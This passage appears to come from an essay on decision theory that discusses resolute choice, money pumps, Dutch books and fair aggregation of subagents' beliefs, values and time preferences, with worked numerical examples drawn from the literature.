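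Trautmann and Wakker conclude that someone who cares about a fair process has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Like Machina, they think it can be reasonable to give up consequentialism, so that the responder accepts a bad draw because she had a good chance. They suspect that most people give up dynamic consistency instead, switching from judging the process to judging the outcome. Experiments had found concern for fair processes mostly when people judged in advance and concern for fair outcomes mostly when they judged afterwards, but none had tested specifically for this inconsistency when Trautmann and Wakker wrote.

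They also suggest that organisations can hold people to a fair process. A firm often has attractive tasks that it can't divide, and an employee who gets a dull one may want to withdraw. Even if nobody involved is resolute, a contract can keep that employee in the team until the next allocation, when they may get an attractive task.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, think that even a sophisticated agent can keep to a fair plan. To adapt their example, suppose the mother can either give the present to a third child, Kim, who would get 1 from it, or toss a coin between Ivy and Jack, in which case the winner would get 0.99. She may prefer the toss because it spreads the chances over two children. But once the coin has landed, she could do slightly more good by giving the present to Kim. A sophisticated mother who expects to do that won't toss the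 coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people use coins to settle things fairly all the time. They propose that a chance of getting something can be a benefit in itself, even to someone who doesn't get it. If the mother ignores the result, she takes that benefit back. Following the coin is then her best option when she has to act, and she can foresee that she will follow it. On their proposal, she also shouldn't toss again, because tossing a second time whenever Ivy wins the first would raise Jack's overall chance to three quarters and lower Ivy's to one quarter.

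This is an attractive account of the mother, but it requires chances to have value of their own. Alice's utilities are for cities, so the payoff table doesn't include the loss of her earlier chance of Atlanta. If the couple add that loss, they change what the outcomes are and face the difficulties raised earlier for Broome's reply. The account also wouldn't help Wei Dai's two AI systems, which care only about paperclips and staples. A system like that would need real resoluteness, or something that forced it to comply, to keep to a fair lottery after losing it.

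### What is a resolute agent doing?

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them. His book is about individuals, but most of his arguments also apply to the couple.

On the most literal reading, the couple prefer Boston once the job has fallen through and go to Atlanta anyway. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's all-things-considered preference at the moment of choice. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended such choices when following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer matters when abandoning the plan is better still. The couple don't meet Gauthier's condition anyway, because without their plan they would now be on their way to Boston, which scores higher than Atlanta when they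 judge afresh.

Alternatively, adopting the plan might change the partners' preferences, as it does if they keep their original weights. Gustafsson raises two objections. First, if an agent has to acquire new preferences to escape the pump, the pump has shown that something was wrong with the old ones. Second, changing one's preferences is an option that the original problem didn't include, and taking it could have drawbacks. If fixing the weights left each partner 0.1 worse off, "otherwise Atlanta" would score only 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. They would no longer want to adopt the plan, and the broker could exploit them again.

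He also raises the second objection against binding oneself. A contract that makes it impossible to leave Atlanta may be sensible, but a couple who can sign one are in a different situation from a couple who can't. This seems right, and it limits the result about policies. That result assumes that the agent can carry out any feasible policy without giving anything up, and some agents can't.

The couple might instead care about keeping their word to themselves. Gustafsson answers that a past decision isn't by itself a reason to act on it now, and that caring about having avoided a money pump amounts to caring about sunk costs. The mildest proposal is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. That would be enough for Machina's mother if she can't toss again, since she is indifferent between the children. But it can't help Alice and Bob, because they strictly prefer Boston when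 they compare the options again.

Gustafsson doesn't think that Machina's mother is irrational, but he explains her choice as Broome would, by counting fairness as part of the outcome, so that she considers only what she can still bring about. Alice could similarly say that moving to Boston would now be a betrayal. But Garrabrant thinks California affects what is fair even if nobody made a promise or feels betrayed. Gustafsson's argument can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that what can no longer happen is irrelevant to what one should do now, and a couple who want their prospects to be fair deny that assumption.

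### Fair at every step, and worse for everyone

Another of Gustafsson's arguments shows what it costs a fair agent to accept his assumption. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, considers the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One version of this view, ex ante prioritarianism, takes each person's expected well-being, transforms it with an increasing function *f* that flattens out at higher levels, and adds up the results:

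*f*(*U*₁) + *f*(*U*₂) + … + *f*(*U*ₙ).

The Nash rule with a disagreement point of zero fits this description, because maximising a product of positive numbers is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. So Gustafsson's argument applies directly to Alice and Bob.

In Gustafsson's example, a fair coin is tossed, and the couple can then leave things as they are or help one partner at the other's expense. Gustafsson proves the result for every function *f* of this kind. The numbers below work when *f* is the logarithm, and Alice's utility is listed first.

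| | Leave things as they are | Help one partner |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 1 | 1.7, 0.5 |
| Tails | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.7 |

Suppose the couple decide after the toss. Helping one partner gives a product of 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is less than 1, so they leave things as they are whichever way the coin lands, and each gets 1. If they had always helped the partner whom the coin favoured, each would have expected ½ × 1.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.1, so being fair at every step leaves both worse off in expectation.

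No broker is involved, and foresight doesn't help the couple, because they have nothing to decide before the toss. Any couple who apply the rule afresh to what is still possible will make the same two choices. But a broker could easily profit by offering to hold them to the better plan for a fee of 0.05 each. They would gladly pay, even though they could have kept to the plan by themselves.

A resolute couple compare policies from their position before the coin toss. Always helping the favoured partner scores 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Leaving things as they are scores 1. Helping after only one of the two outcomes gives one partner 1.35 and the other 0.75, for a score of about 1.01. So they choose the plan that is best for both, as the proof requires.

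Gustafsson grants this, but objects that the resolute version gives up what made the view attractive. Once the coin has landed heads, everyone knows that Bob will lose. The couple still leave him with a utility of 0.5 so that Alice can have 1.7, although the view was supposed to give more weight to benefits to the worse off. The move to Atlanta has the same problem, since it leaves Bob with 0.1 and Alice with 1. Someone who didn't know about California would be unlikely to guess that the couple had chosen Atlanta for the sake of fairness.

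The objection doesn't undermine the proof, since the resolute couple are still safe from the broker. But it shows that "fair" means different things before and after the news. A couple who only require their prospects to be fair can accept Bob's bad luck. If they also want each result to look fair by itself, they will be tempted by Boston, and giving in repeatedly leaves both of them worse off.

### Which starting point counts?

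A resolute couple also have to know when their plan began. Alice and Bob made theirs last week, when the chance of California was 80%, and it sends them to Atlanta if they don't go to California. A year earlier, they might have put that chance at 5%. At that probability, "otherwise Boston" scores 0.168 and "otherwise Atlanta" scores 0.141, so a couple who had planned then would go to Boston instead. Either couple is protected from the money pump because they chose a policy once and kept to it, but the two couples disagree about what is fair to Bob.

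Gustafsson thinks any choice of starting point is arbitrary, because where a decision tree begins depends on how we draw it. He considers starting from the first choice each agent ever faces. In the coin example, suppose Alice decides if the coin lands heads, Bob decides if it lands tails, and neither has made a decision before. Each agent's starting point then comes after the toss, and whoever decides leaves things as they are, which is worse for both. A single starting point for everyone would solve that problem, and the beginning of time is the least arbitrary candidate. But someone who might never have existed may have no well-defined expectation at the beginning of time. Subagents face the same difficulty, since a person can acquire a wish at forty that played no part in any plan made at twenty.

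Garrabrant extends his example to a case where no plan exists. The couple get the job offer and decide on California without ever discussing the alternatives. Overnight the money and the offer disappear. He suggests that they may now ask what they would have chosen if they had considered this possibility in advance, conclude that it would have been Atlanta, and go there. But they have to invent a probability for the job to work this out, and any figure below one in nine leads to Boston. Alice does better if they remember the job as likely, and Bob does better if they remember it as unlikely.

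The proof covers only policies that the agent compared at the start, and nobody can foresee every offer. A couple who refuse anything that wasn't in the plan will be safe, but they will also turn down improvements, such as a house in a third city that both would prefer to Atlanta. To tell an improvement from a money pump, they can ask which policy they would have chosen if they had known that the offer was coming. If they had known about the broker's first offer, they would still have chosen "otherwise Atlanta", because paying him later was always worse than naming Boston. If they had known about the house in the third city, they would have chosen a different policy, so they should move there.

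This works well for new options, but it is harder to know what to do about evidence that the starting point was mistaken. Suppose the couple learn that the employer had promised the job to someone else before Bob applied. They thought they had an 80% chance of California, but in a sense they never had any. If they treat this as ordinary bad news, they go to Atlanta. If they treat it as correcting the calculation, the chance was zero and Boston is fairer. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that there is a general trade-off: an agent that lets its actions depend on more information can adapt better but is easier to exploit. The right amount of information depends on the beliefs the agent started with.

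One commenter on that post proposes ignoring observations while accepting the results of further thought. Alice and Bob could then correct an arithmetical mistake in their estimate, but could not revise it based on what they had learned about the employer. The author replies that the distinction between observation and thought is less sharp than it looks, and that other agents may draw it differently. The second problem is more serious for two subagents, because Alice and Bob may each resolutely keep to the plan that was best given their own original estimate and still arrive in different cities.

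## What is fair when subagents differ in beliefs or patience?

Alice and Bob end up in different cities because each planned alone. They could choose one policy together, but they would need a way to combine their conflicting estimates. If they average the estimates each time they make a decision, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from them, even though averaging looks fair because it always gives both opinions equal weight.

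### A Dutch book against equal weights

Lena and Max share an account and are about to watch two tosses of a bent coin. Lena's credence in heads is 0.9 for each toss and Max's is 0.1. Both are sure how the coin is bent, so neither expects to learn anything about the second toss from the first. When someone offers them a bet, they average their credences and accept if the price is fair by that average.

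Before the first toss, the average credence in heads is 0.5. Lena's credence in two heads is 0.81 and Max's is 0.01, so the average is 0.41. If they bet now on a second head, on condition that the first toss lands heads, their price is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. It is high because a first head is much more likely if Lena is right. But if the first toss lands heads, they average again. Lena's credence in another head is still 0.9 and Max's is still 0.1, so the price drops to 0.5.

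The bookmaker sells them two bets and may buy one back:

- For $0.82, a ticket that pays $1 if the second toss lands heads, with a refund if the first lands tails.
- For $0.16, a side bet that pays $0.32 if the first toss lands heads.
- If the first toss lands heads, he buys the ticket back for $0.50.

| First toss | Ticket | Side bet | Their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$0.32 | +$0.16 | −$0.16 |
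| Tails | $0 | −$0.16 | −$0.16 |

The recipe comes from the philosopher David Lewis. It works against anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule, which requires a new credence to equal the old credence conditional on what one has learned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sure loss is the gap between the two prices times the probability of the news, here 0.32 × 0.5. The bookmaker has to know in advance how his victims will revise their credences, which he can because Lena and Max follow a fixed rule. The recipe also requires possible pieces of news that don't overlap, like heads and tails here, because when they overlap a bookmaker can sometimes exploit even people who follow Bayes' rule.

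At every moment, Lena and Max have an equal say and their joint credences obey the axioms of probability. Unlike the siblings' votes, their rule also takes account of how confident each of them is. If resetting the weights to equal at each step is enough for fairness, a fair agent can face a guaranteed loss.

They can close the gap by updating the weights. After a head, they multiply each partner's weight by the probability that partner gave to heads, which turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 once rescaled to add up to 1. The new average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the bookmaker has to pay as much for the ticket as he charged. The account now follows Bayes' rule, although neither partner has changed their mind about the coin. Promising Max that his weight will never fall below a fifth would protect them only partly, because the price after a head would be 0.74 and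 the bookmaker could still make four cents for certain.

### Critch's theorem

The weights shift in the same way in any efficient plan made by people who disagree. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider several principals who build one agent, such as a company, a robot or an AI system, to act for them all. The principals have different utilities and beliefs, and they want a policy that is Pareto-efficient ex ante when each principal judges it by their own beliefs.

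According to the paper's main result, Critch's theorem for short, an efficient policy has some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that, after any observations *o*, the agent chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂[*U*₂ | *o*].

*P*₁(*o*) is the probability the first principal assigned in advance to observing *o*, given the agent's actions so far. *E*₁[*U*₁ | *o*] is the utility this principal now expects from the action. Each principal's weight is therefore its starting weight times the probability it assigned to what has happened.

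The proof is short. If the principals can also choose between policies by lot, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum *w*₁*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*E*₂[*U*₂], as the Nash choice did in the couple's case. Suppose the agent will see either red or green before it acts. The first principal's expectation then splits into

*P*₁(red) × *E*₁[*U*₁ | red] + *P*₁(green) × *E*₁[*U*₁ | green],

and the second principal's splits in the same way. What the agent does on seeing red affects only the red terms, so it has to make the weighted sum of the red terms as large as possible. That is the formula above. If the principals share their beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

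In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between two owners. A whole cake is worth 30 to either owner, half a cake 20, and none 0. One owner is 90% sure the cake will be red and the other is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to the first owner when it is red and to the second when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights lead to this policy. Equal weights always produce an equal division, and an owner whose weight is more than two thirds always gets the whole cake.

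Both owners accept the policy beforehand because each expects to be the better forecaster. Lena and Max would too, because each expects their own weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.82 on average after the first toss.

They can't both be right, and the loser may regret the agreement. Once the cake turns out to be red, the second owner gets nothing and would prefer half. Max's position is worse. After ten heads in a row, his share of the weight is about one in 3.5 billion. But he was certain how the coin was bent, so he thinks he has been very unlucky and still expects tails. He can admit that he had good reasons to agree to the policy and still think the tosses are no reason for him to lose his say. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract succeeds only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after their bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs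 and have already learned what they can from their disagreement.

The loser doesn't always lose everything. If half a cake were worth 28 to each owner, both would prefer an equal split to a bet on the whole cake with an expected value of 27, and the robot would divide the cake equally whatever the cake's colour. The weights would still change, but the owners would be too averse to risk to bet the whole cake.

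The theorem leaves the starting weights open, but a fairness rule can set them. Suppose Alice still puts the chance of the job in California at 80%, Bob puts it at 50%, and they use the Nash rule to choose a policy. If *p* is the chance that they move to Atlanta when there is no job, Alice expects 0.5 + 0.1*p* and Bob expects 0.65 − 0.1*p*. The product is largest at *p* = 0.75, where each expects 0.575. If Bob had shared Alice's estimate, *p* would have been 1. Their supporting weights are equal, but Bob gave a probability of 0.5 to there being no job, and Alice gave it only 0.2. If there is no job, his weight therefore becomes 2.5 times hers, which is exactly the ratio at which Atlanta and Boston tie. They then draw lots and move to the same city.

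### Influence as money

Max could reach the same weights by betting, even if the formula that changes them seems arbitrary to him. Suppose he and Lena each own $10 of the account and follow the Kelly rule, as Ben and Carla did. The price of a ticket on heads is 0.5, so Lena stakes $8 on heads and Max stakes $8 on tails. If the coin lands heads, Lena has $18 and Max has $2. Lena then owns 90% of the money and Max owns 10%, so the price of the next ticket on heads is 0.82.

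*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that in a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, and each bettor's share of the wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would revise the probability that this bettor is right. In one simulation, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and held fixed, randomly chosen credences. After 10 heads in 15 tosses, the richest bettors were those whose credence in heads was close to two thirds. Because the credences were fixed, the price moved only because wealth shifted between bettors.

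The market also forecasts nearly as well as its best member. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of ln(1/*q*) after each toss, where *q* is the credence they gave to the result. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total penalty never exceeds a given bettor's by more than ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. For Lena and Max, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many tosses there are and even if an opponent chooses the results. An average that resets after every toss has no such limit, and during a long run of heads its penalty exceeds Lena's by about 0.59 per toss.

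A bettor can lose influence more slowly by staking less. If Lena and Max both stake half of what the Kelly rule recommends, they have $14 and $6 after the coin lands heads, and the next price is 0.66. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half the Kelly stake is equivalent to making full Kelly bets after moving one's credence halfway towards the market price. Max keeps more of his money than he would with full Kelly bets because he acts as if he partly believed the group.

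Logical induction uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The traders are simple computer programs, and the method sets prices so that no such program can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than immunity to Dutch books, since an outsider may win something before the prices adjust. *The Bayesian Tyrant*, a forum parable, uses a royal betting hall to explain one difference from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The king requires every trader to register a probability distribution in advance and revise it only by Bayes' rule. Most traders leave, and the exiles eventually overthrow him. The commentary argues that money can flow between traders as Bayes' rule requires even if the traders revise their opinions in other ways. If Bayes' rule is best for an individual trader, those who follow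 it will get rich without anyone making it compulsory. So a market can reward subagents for forecasting well without requiring them to reason in a particular way.

### One belief for the whole group

Critch's theorem evaluates each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs. A more familiar approach gives the group one credence and one utility function. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate a problem with this approach using two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85% sure that he would win. Each therefore expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both want to fight. But if we average their credences and their utilities separately, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins, so the group would reject a duel that both members want.

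A better way of averaging won't remove this conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that it adopts any belief all its members share, and that it chooses efficiently. They prove that one member must then dictate the group's beliefs. Philippe Mongin extended the problem in 1995 to groups that needn't combine beliefs and values separately. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, summarises Mongin's result as showing that a group whose members have different beliefs can't both maximise expected utility and respect all their unanimous preferences. The exception is again a group in which one member dictates.

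The cake robot prefers to give the cake to one owner when the cake is red and to the other when it is green, as if the colour mattered in itself. The robot isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't have a single credence and a utility function over divisions of the cake. Similarly, an efficient policy for the two gentlemen would let them fight.

Gilboa and colleagues think unanimity deserves less respect when it rests on contradictory beliefs. They therefore require the group to respect a unanimous preference only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. It follows that the group's utility and its credence must each be a weighted sum of its members'. The gentlemen agree to the duel only because they disagree both about who would win and about who should. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that their agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, though they don't claim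 that the duel is therefore wrong.

A group that follows this advice has one credence and one utility function, so a bookmaker can't exploit it as long as it averages its subagents' credences once and then follows Bayes' rule. Updating this way amounts to letting the subagents' weights change with the evidence. If the group instead averages again after every piece of news, a bookmaker may be able to exploit it.

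Dietrich uses the geometric mean to average credences while still following Bayes' rule. This method is called geometric or logarithmic pooling, and ordinary averaging is called linear pooling. For Lena and Max, geometric pooling means multiplying their credences in each possible result of the two tosses, taking the square root, and rescaling the square roots to add up to 1. The product is 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081 for two heads and 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081 for a head followed by a tail. The other two results have the same product, so each of the four results gets a credence of 0.25.

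| Rule | Price of a second head, given a first | Price after a first head | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights renewed | 0.82 | 0.50 | $0.16 |
| Linear, moving weights | 0.82 | 0.82 | none |
| Geometric, equal weights throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

Dietrich proves that a group must combine beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly if it follows Bayes' rule on public news, responds continuously to its members' preferences, and respects unanimous indifference when they share all their beliefs. The proof assumes more than two possible states of the world. Combining beliefs linearly violates these conditions even if the weights depend on the members' current preferences, unless one member's beliefs get all the weight. The result doesn't apply to Critch's weights because they depend on history. Before the second toss, Lena and Max each have the same credences about it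 as they had about the first, and only the record of the first toss gives Lena more influence.

Geometric pooling lets Max keep an equal say forever, but this means that the pooled credence in another head is still 0.5 after a hundred heads. The pool can also override an opinion that both partners share. Lena expects two heads and Max expects two tails, so each has a credence of 0.82 that the two tosses will match, but the geometric pool gives a match only 0.5. The account would therefore sell a ticket on a match for $0.60, although both owners think it is worth $0.82.

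Dietrich would reply that their agreement is indirectly spurious, because they reach the same number from contradictory beliefs. In his example, everyone in a group expects Brexit to harm the economy. Some think government advisers predicted harm and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. This is a good reason to be wary of the agreed number, but it is hard to see why Lena and Max should settle on 0.5, which neither of them believes. The account isn't open to a sure loss, but both owners would expect it to lose money on the sale.

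### When one partner is more patient

A similar problem arises if the subagents agree about the facts but differ in patience. Nora and Otto spend their money on things they both enjoy. Nora has a discount factor of 0.9, which means she multiplies the value of a dollar by 0.9 for each period she has to wait. Otto's discount factor is 0.5. To choose between options, they add their two valuations of each with equal weight and pick the one with the larger sum.

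| Choice | Sum for $10 earlier | Sum for $14 later |
|---|---|---|
| $10 now or $14 next period | 10 + 10 = 20 | 12.6 + 7 = 19.6 |
| $10 in period 10 or $14 in period 11 | 3.49 + 0.01 = 3.50 | 4.39 + 0.01 = 4.40 |

They take the $10 now, but for the distant choice they plan to wait for the $14, because Otto cares so little about periods 10 and 11 that Nora's preference decides. When period 10 arrives, the choice looks like the one in the first row, and they reverse their plan. A broker can profit from this reversal. If they are due $10 in period 10, he charges ten cents now to exchange it for $14 in period 11, and another ten cents in period 10 to change it back.

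In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that if at least two members have different discount factors, a group that respects unanimous preferences can be time consistent only if it is dictatorial. The problem is therefore not specific to equal weights. The proof assumes that all members share the same stream of consumption and value it by adding up discounted utilities, and that the group has a smooth utility function over these streams. Time consistency here means that the ranking of two streams doesn't change when both move a period later behind the same first period, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical. The journal version (2015) adds that non-dictatorial voting leads to cycles.

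The reason is that time consistency in this sense requires the group to use a single discount factor. Suppose Nora and Otto compromise on 0.7. Someone offers them $47 now and $100 in two periods, in exchange for $140 next period.

- Nora: 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2
- Otto: 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2
- The compromise: 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2

Nora and Otto both want to accept the offer, Nora mainly for the later payment and Otto for the earlier one, but under the compromise discount factor the group rejects it. Jackson and Yariv's proof constructs such an offer for any discount factor that isn't one of the members' own.

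They also think the result may explain some of individuals' impatience. A group that maximises a weighted sum is present-biased, meaning it is less patient about near choices than about distant ones. Nora and Otto together discount the next period by a factor of 0.7 but the step from period 10 to period 11 by almost 0.9. In an early abstract in *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv conclude that a decision maker who embodies several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent.

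That conclusion is too strong if "time-inconsistent" means that the decision maker will abandon its plans. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv implicitly combine two requirements. They use "time consistency" only for the first, that a plan that is best today should still be best tomorrow. The second, time invariance, is that the group should rank possible futures the same way at every date. A group whose members have different discount factors can satisfy either requirement but not both, unless it has a dictator.

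Millner and Heal show that such a group keeps to its plans if and only if each member's weight in period *t* is proportional to

(starting weight) × (discount factor)*ᵗ*.

By period 10, Nora's weight has fallen to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 of its original value and Otto's to 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. Nora now has 99.7% of the total weight, so they wait for the $14 as planned and the broker earns nothing. They could get the same result by keeping equal weights and always counting utility from period 0, so changing the weights in this way is another form of resolute choice.

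This has the same structure as Critch's theorem. Jackson and Yariv note that time periods correspond to possible states of the world, and discount factors to probabilities. Max loses influence after a head because his original evaluation gave that situation little weight, and Otto loses influence in period 10 for the same reason. But Otto hasn't been wrong about anything. He wants the $10 in period 10 as much as he wanted it in period 0, yet he has almost no say because his earlier self cared little about that period.

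Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which people chose payments for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the paper's definition. Millner and Heal object that nobody had to return to an earlier plan, so the experiments couldn't show whether anyone would abandon one. They prefer a study by Adams and others of household spending, which they read as evidence that many couples behave as if each partner's weight changed in the way that keeps plans stable.

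### Equal at the start or equal throughout

Millner and Heal use a story about twins to argue for starting from a fixed date. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune when they turn 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then returns and divides whatever is left equally, she takes money from Bertha and gives it to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair. Dividing the money again also encourages waste. If Bertha knows the planner will come back, she can expect to keep only half of every dollar she saves, so she has a reason to spend as fast as her sister.

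The twins have separate shares, which makes it easy to hold Ada responsible. Lena and Max are in a similar position if they bet with their own money, because Max can see which bets lost him his influence. Nora and Otto share everything they buy. Otto's early influence may have made some spending happen sooner for both of them, but he has no separate budget that he has visibly used up.

Subagents can keep an equal say throughout and still be safe from a bookmaker, as Lena and Max do with geometric pooling. Nora and Otto can do the same by always using one discount factor, such as the geometric mean of their own (about 0.67). They would then never abandon a plan, but they would turn down the offer of $47 and $100 that both want. If their weights shift over time, they can accept the offer, but Otto loses influence later. Resetting the weights to equal each period lets them accept it and preserves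 Otto's influence, but it also lets the broker exploit them. A group that wants equality at every step must therefore choose between risking a sure loss and sometimes overruling all its members.

How bad it is for Otto to lose his influence depends on whether he is still the same subagent in period 10. Garrabrant split the wish to play games into one subagent for each possible world, and someone could likewise split Otto's impatience into one subagent for each period. The Otto of period 10 would then have his own claim, which the Otto of period 0 had no right to trade away. Millner and Heal consider a similar case, in which a nation discovers oil and must decide how much to leave for later generations. A plan can give every generation, including those not yet born, a fixed weight from the beginning and still be time-consistent. But to follow it, the people alive at each date would have to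 set aside their own opinions about how much the future matters, and Millner and Heal think they are more likely to decide by weighing those opinions again.

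## Can vetoes, trades and contracts between subagents do the work?

The broker profits from Nora and Otto because the group follows Nora's preference in the first exchange and Otto's in the second. If each of them could veto any exchange, Otto would block the first one and the broker would earn nothing. Giving every subagent a veto also looks fair, because the group can't make any of them worse off without their consent.

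### A committee that has to be unanimous

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that owns a pizza and may swap it for another. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They accept a swap only if it makes neither of them worse off. So they will swap a plain pizza for any other, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

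The committee neither prefers one topping to the other nor is indifferent between them, which violates the completeness axiom. An indifferent committee would choose the mushroom pizza if it came with a dollar, but here the member who loves pepperoni may still refuse.

No series of swaps can bring such a committee back to a pizza it has given up, or leave it with a worse one. Every swap it accepts raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so the sum of their utilities rises each time. Vetoes would protect the three siblings with the holiday fund in the same way, because Finn would refuse to leave the coast.

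Vetoes also stop the bookmaker. If Ben and Carla both have to approve every bet, their account buys rain tickets only below $0.40 and sells them only above $0.70. Ben then expects to gain from every bet the account makes, so together the bets can't lose money in every outcome. This is also true for bets made at different times, as long as Ben follows Bayes' rule.

The argument doesn't depend on Carla's veto. One consistent subagent who shares in the losses and can block any bet is enough to protect the account, even if the other members have inconsistent beliefs or no veto. Giving every member an equal veto may be fairer, but it doesn't protect the account any better.

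Wentworth also argues in the other direction, from preferences to committees. Any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee that requires unanimity. One can place the options in a space where one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher in every dimension, and treat each dimension as a member's utility. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension, which is two in the pizza example. Wentworth takes this as support for the idea that people are made of negotiating subagents. But the result only shows that such a committee would behave in the same way, and an agent whose preferences have gaps needn't contain subagents with preferences of their own. He left the extension to uncertain outcomes as an open problem.

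A veto favours whoever likes the present arrangement. If Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, the one who prefers the city they already live in can block a move. The veto also doesn't determine where they should live if they have no home yet.

### Gains that the committee turns down

Suppose an outsider will toss a coin. On heads he offers a deal that gives Gail $100 and costs Hugo $1, and on tails he offers the reverse. Once the coin has landed, whoever would lose the dollar vetoes the deal, so both get nothing. If they had given up their vetoes before the toss, each would have expected to gain $49.50.

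*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, retracts his earlier claim that nothing need be wrong with such preferences. The two appear in their own example, as David and John, with these utilities for five pizzas:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza. One neighbour will swap it for anchovy, and another will swap anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza although both would rather have pepperoni. John would veto it even if he looked ahead, because he would foresee that David would veto the second swap once they had the anchovy pizza.

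A broker can now offer to exchange mushroom directly for pepperoni for a small fee, and both subagents will accept. They end up better off than they started, so this isn't a Dutch book. But it is a money pump as defined earlier, because they paid for a pizza they could have got through two free swaps. The vetoes prevent the committee from ending up worse off than it started, but not from paying for something it could have had for free.

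Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Under it, they together rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both gain depends on which offers they expect. In the post's model, offers arrive at random, and each is an offer to replace whatever pizza they have at the time. Suppose that John and David start with cheese and will receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. Their chances of ending up with each pizza are then as follows, in sixty-fourths:

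| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Both promises | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| David's promise binds with chance 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

In the last row, they draw lots as soon as they sign to decide whether David's promise will count. This keeps the chance of anchovy the same as with vetoes and only moves 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Here both would gain even without the lots, but with other offers, a contract that binds them both for certain could leave one of them worse off.

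Wentworth and Lorell argue that a lottery of this kind is available whenever the group prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option (anchovy, in the example). If no such trio exists, one can sort the options into tiers, so that the group has no preference between options in the same tier and prefers every option in a higher tier to every option in a lower one. Numbering the tiers from worst to best then gives a utility function. So subagents who can sign contracts have a reason to keep signing them until together they act like a single utility maximiser.

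John and David still have to agree on the probability that David's promise binds. Both gain if it is above 5/12, but David wants it as low as possible and John wants it to be 1. The Nash rule, with vetoes as the disagreement point, gives about 0.79. Any of these contracts would remove the troublesome gaps and so protect them from the broker, even one that gives nearly all the gain to David. A fair division may help get both to sign.

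The contract doesn't restore the independence axiom either. Under the Nash rule, John and David prefer drawing lots between the two versions of the contract to signing either version outright, just as the mother prefers to toss her coin.

### Does an agent have to fill the gaps?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley commented on *Why Not Subagents?* that its argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences. He calls this way the myopic veto rule, because the agent compares each offer only with what it has now.

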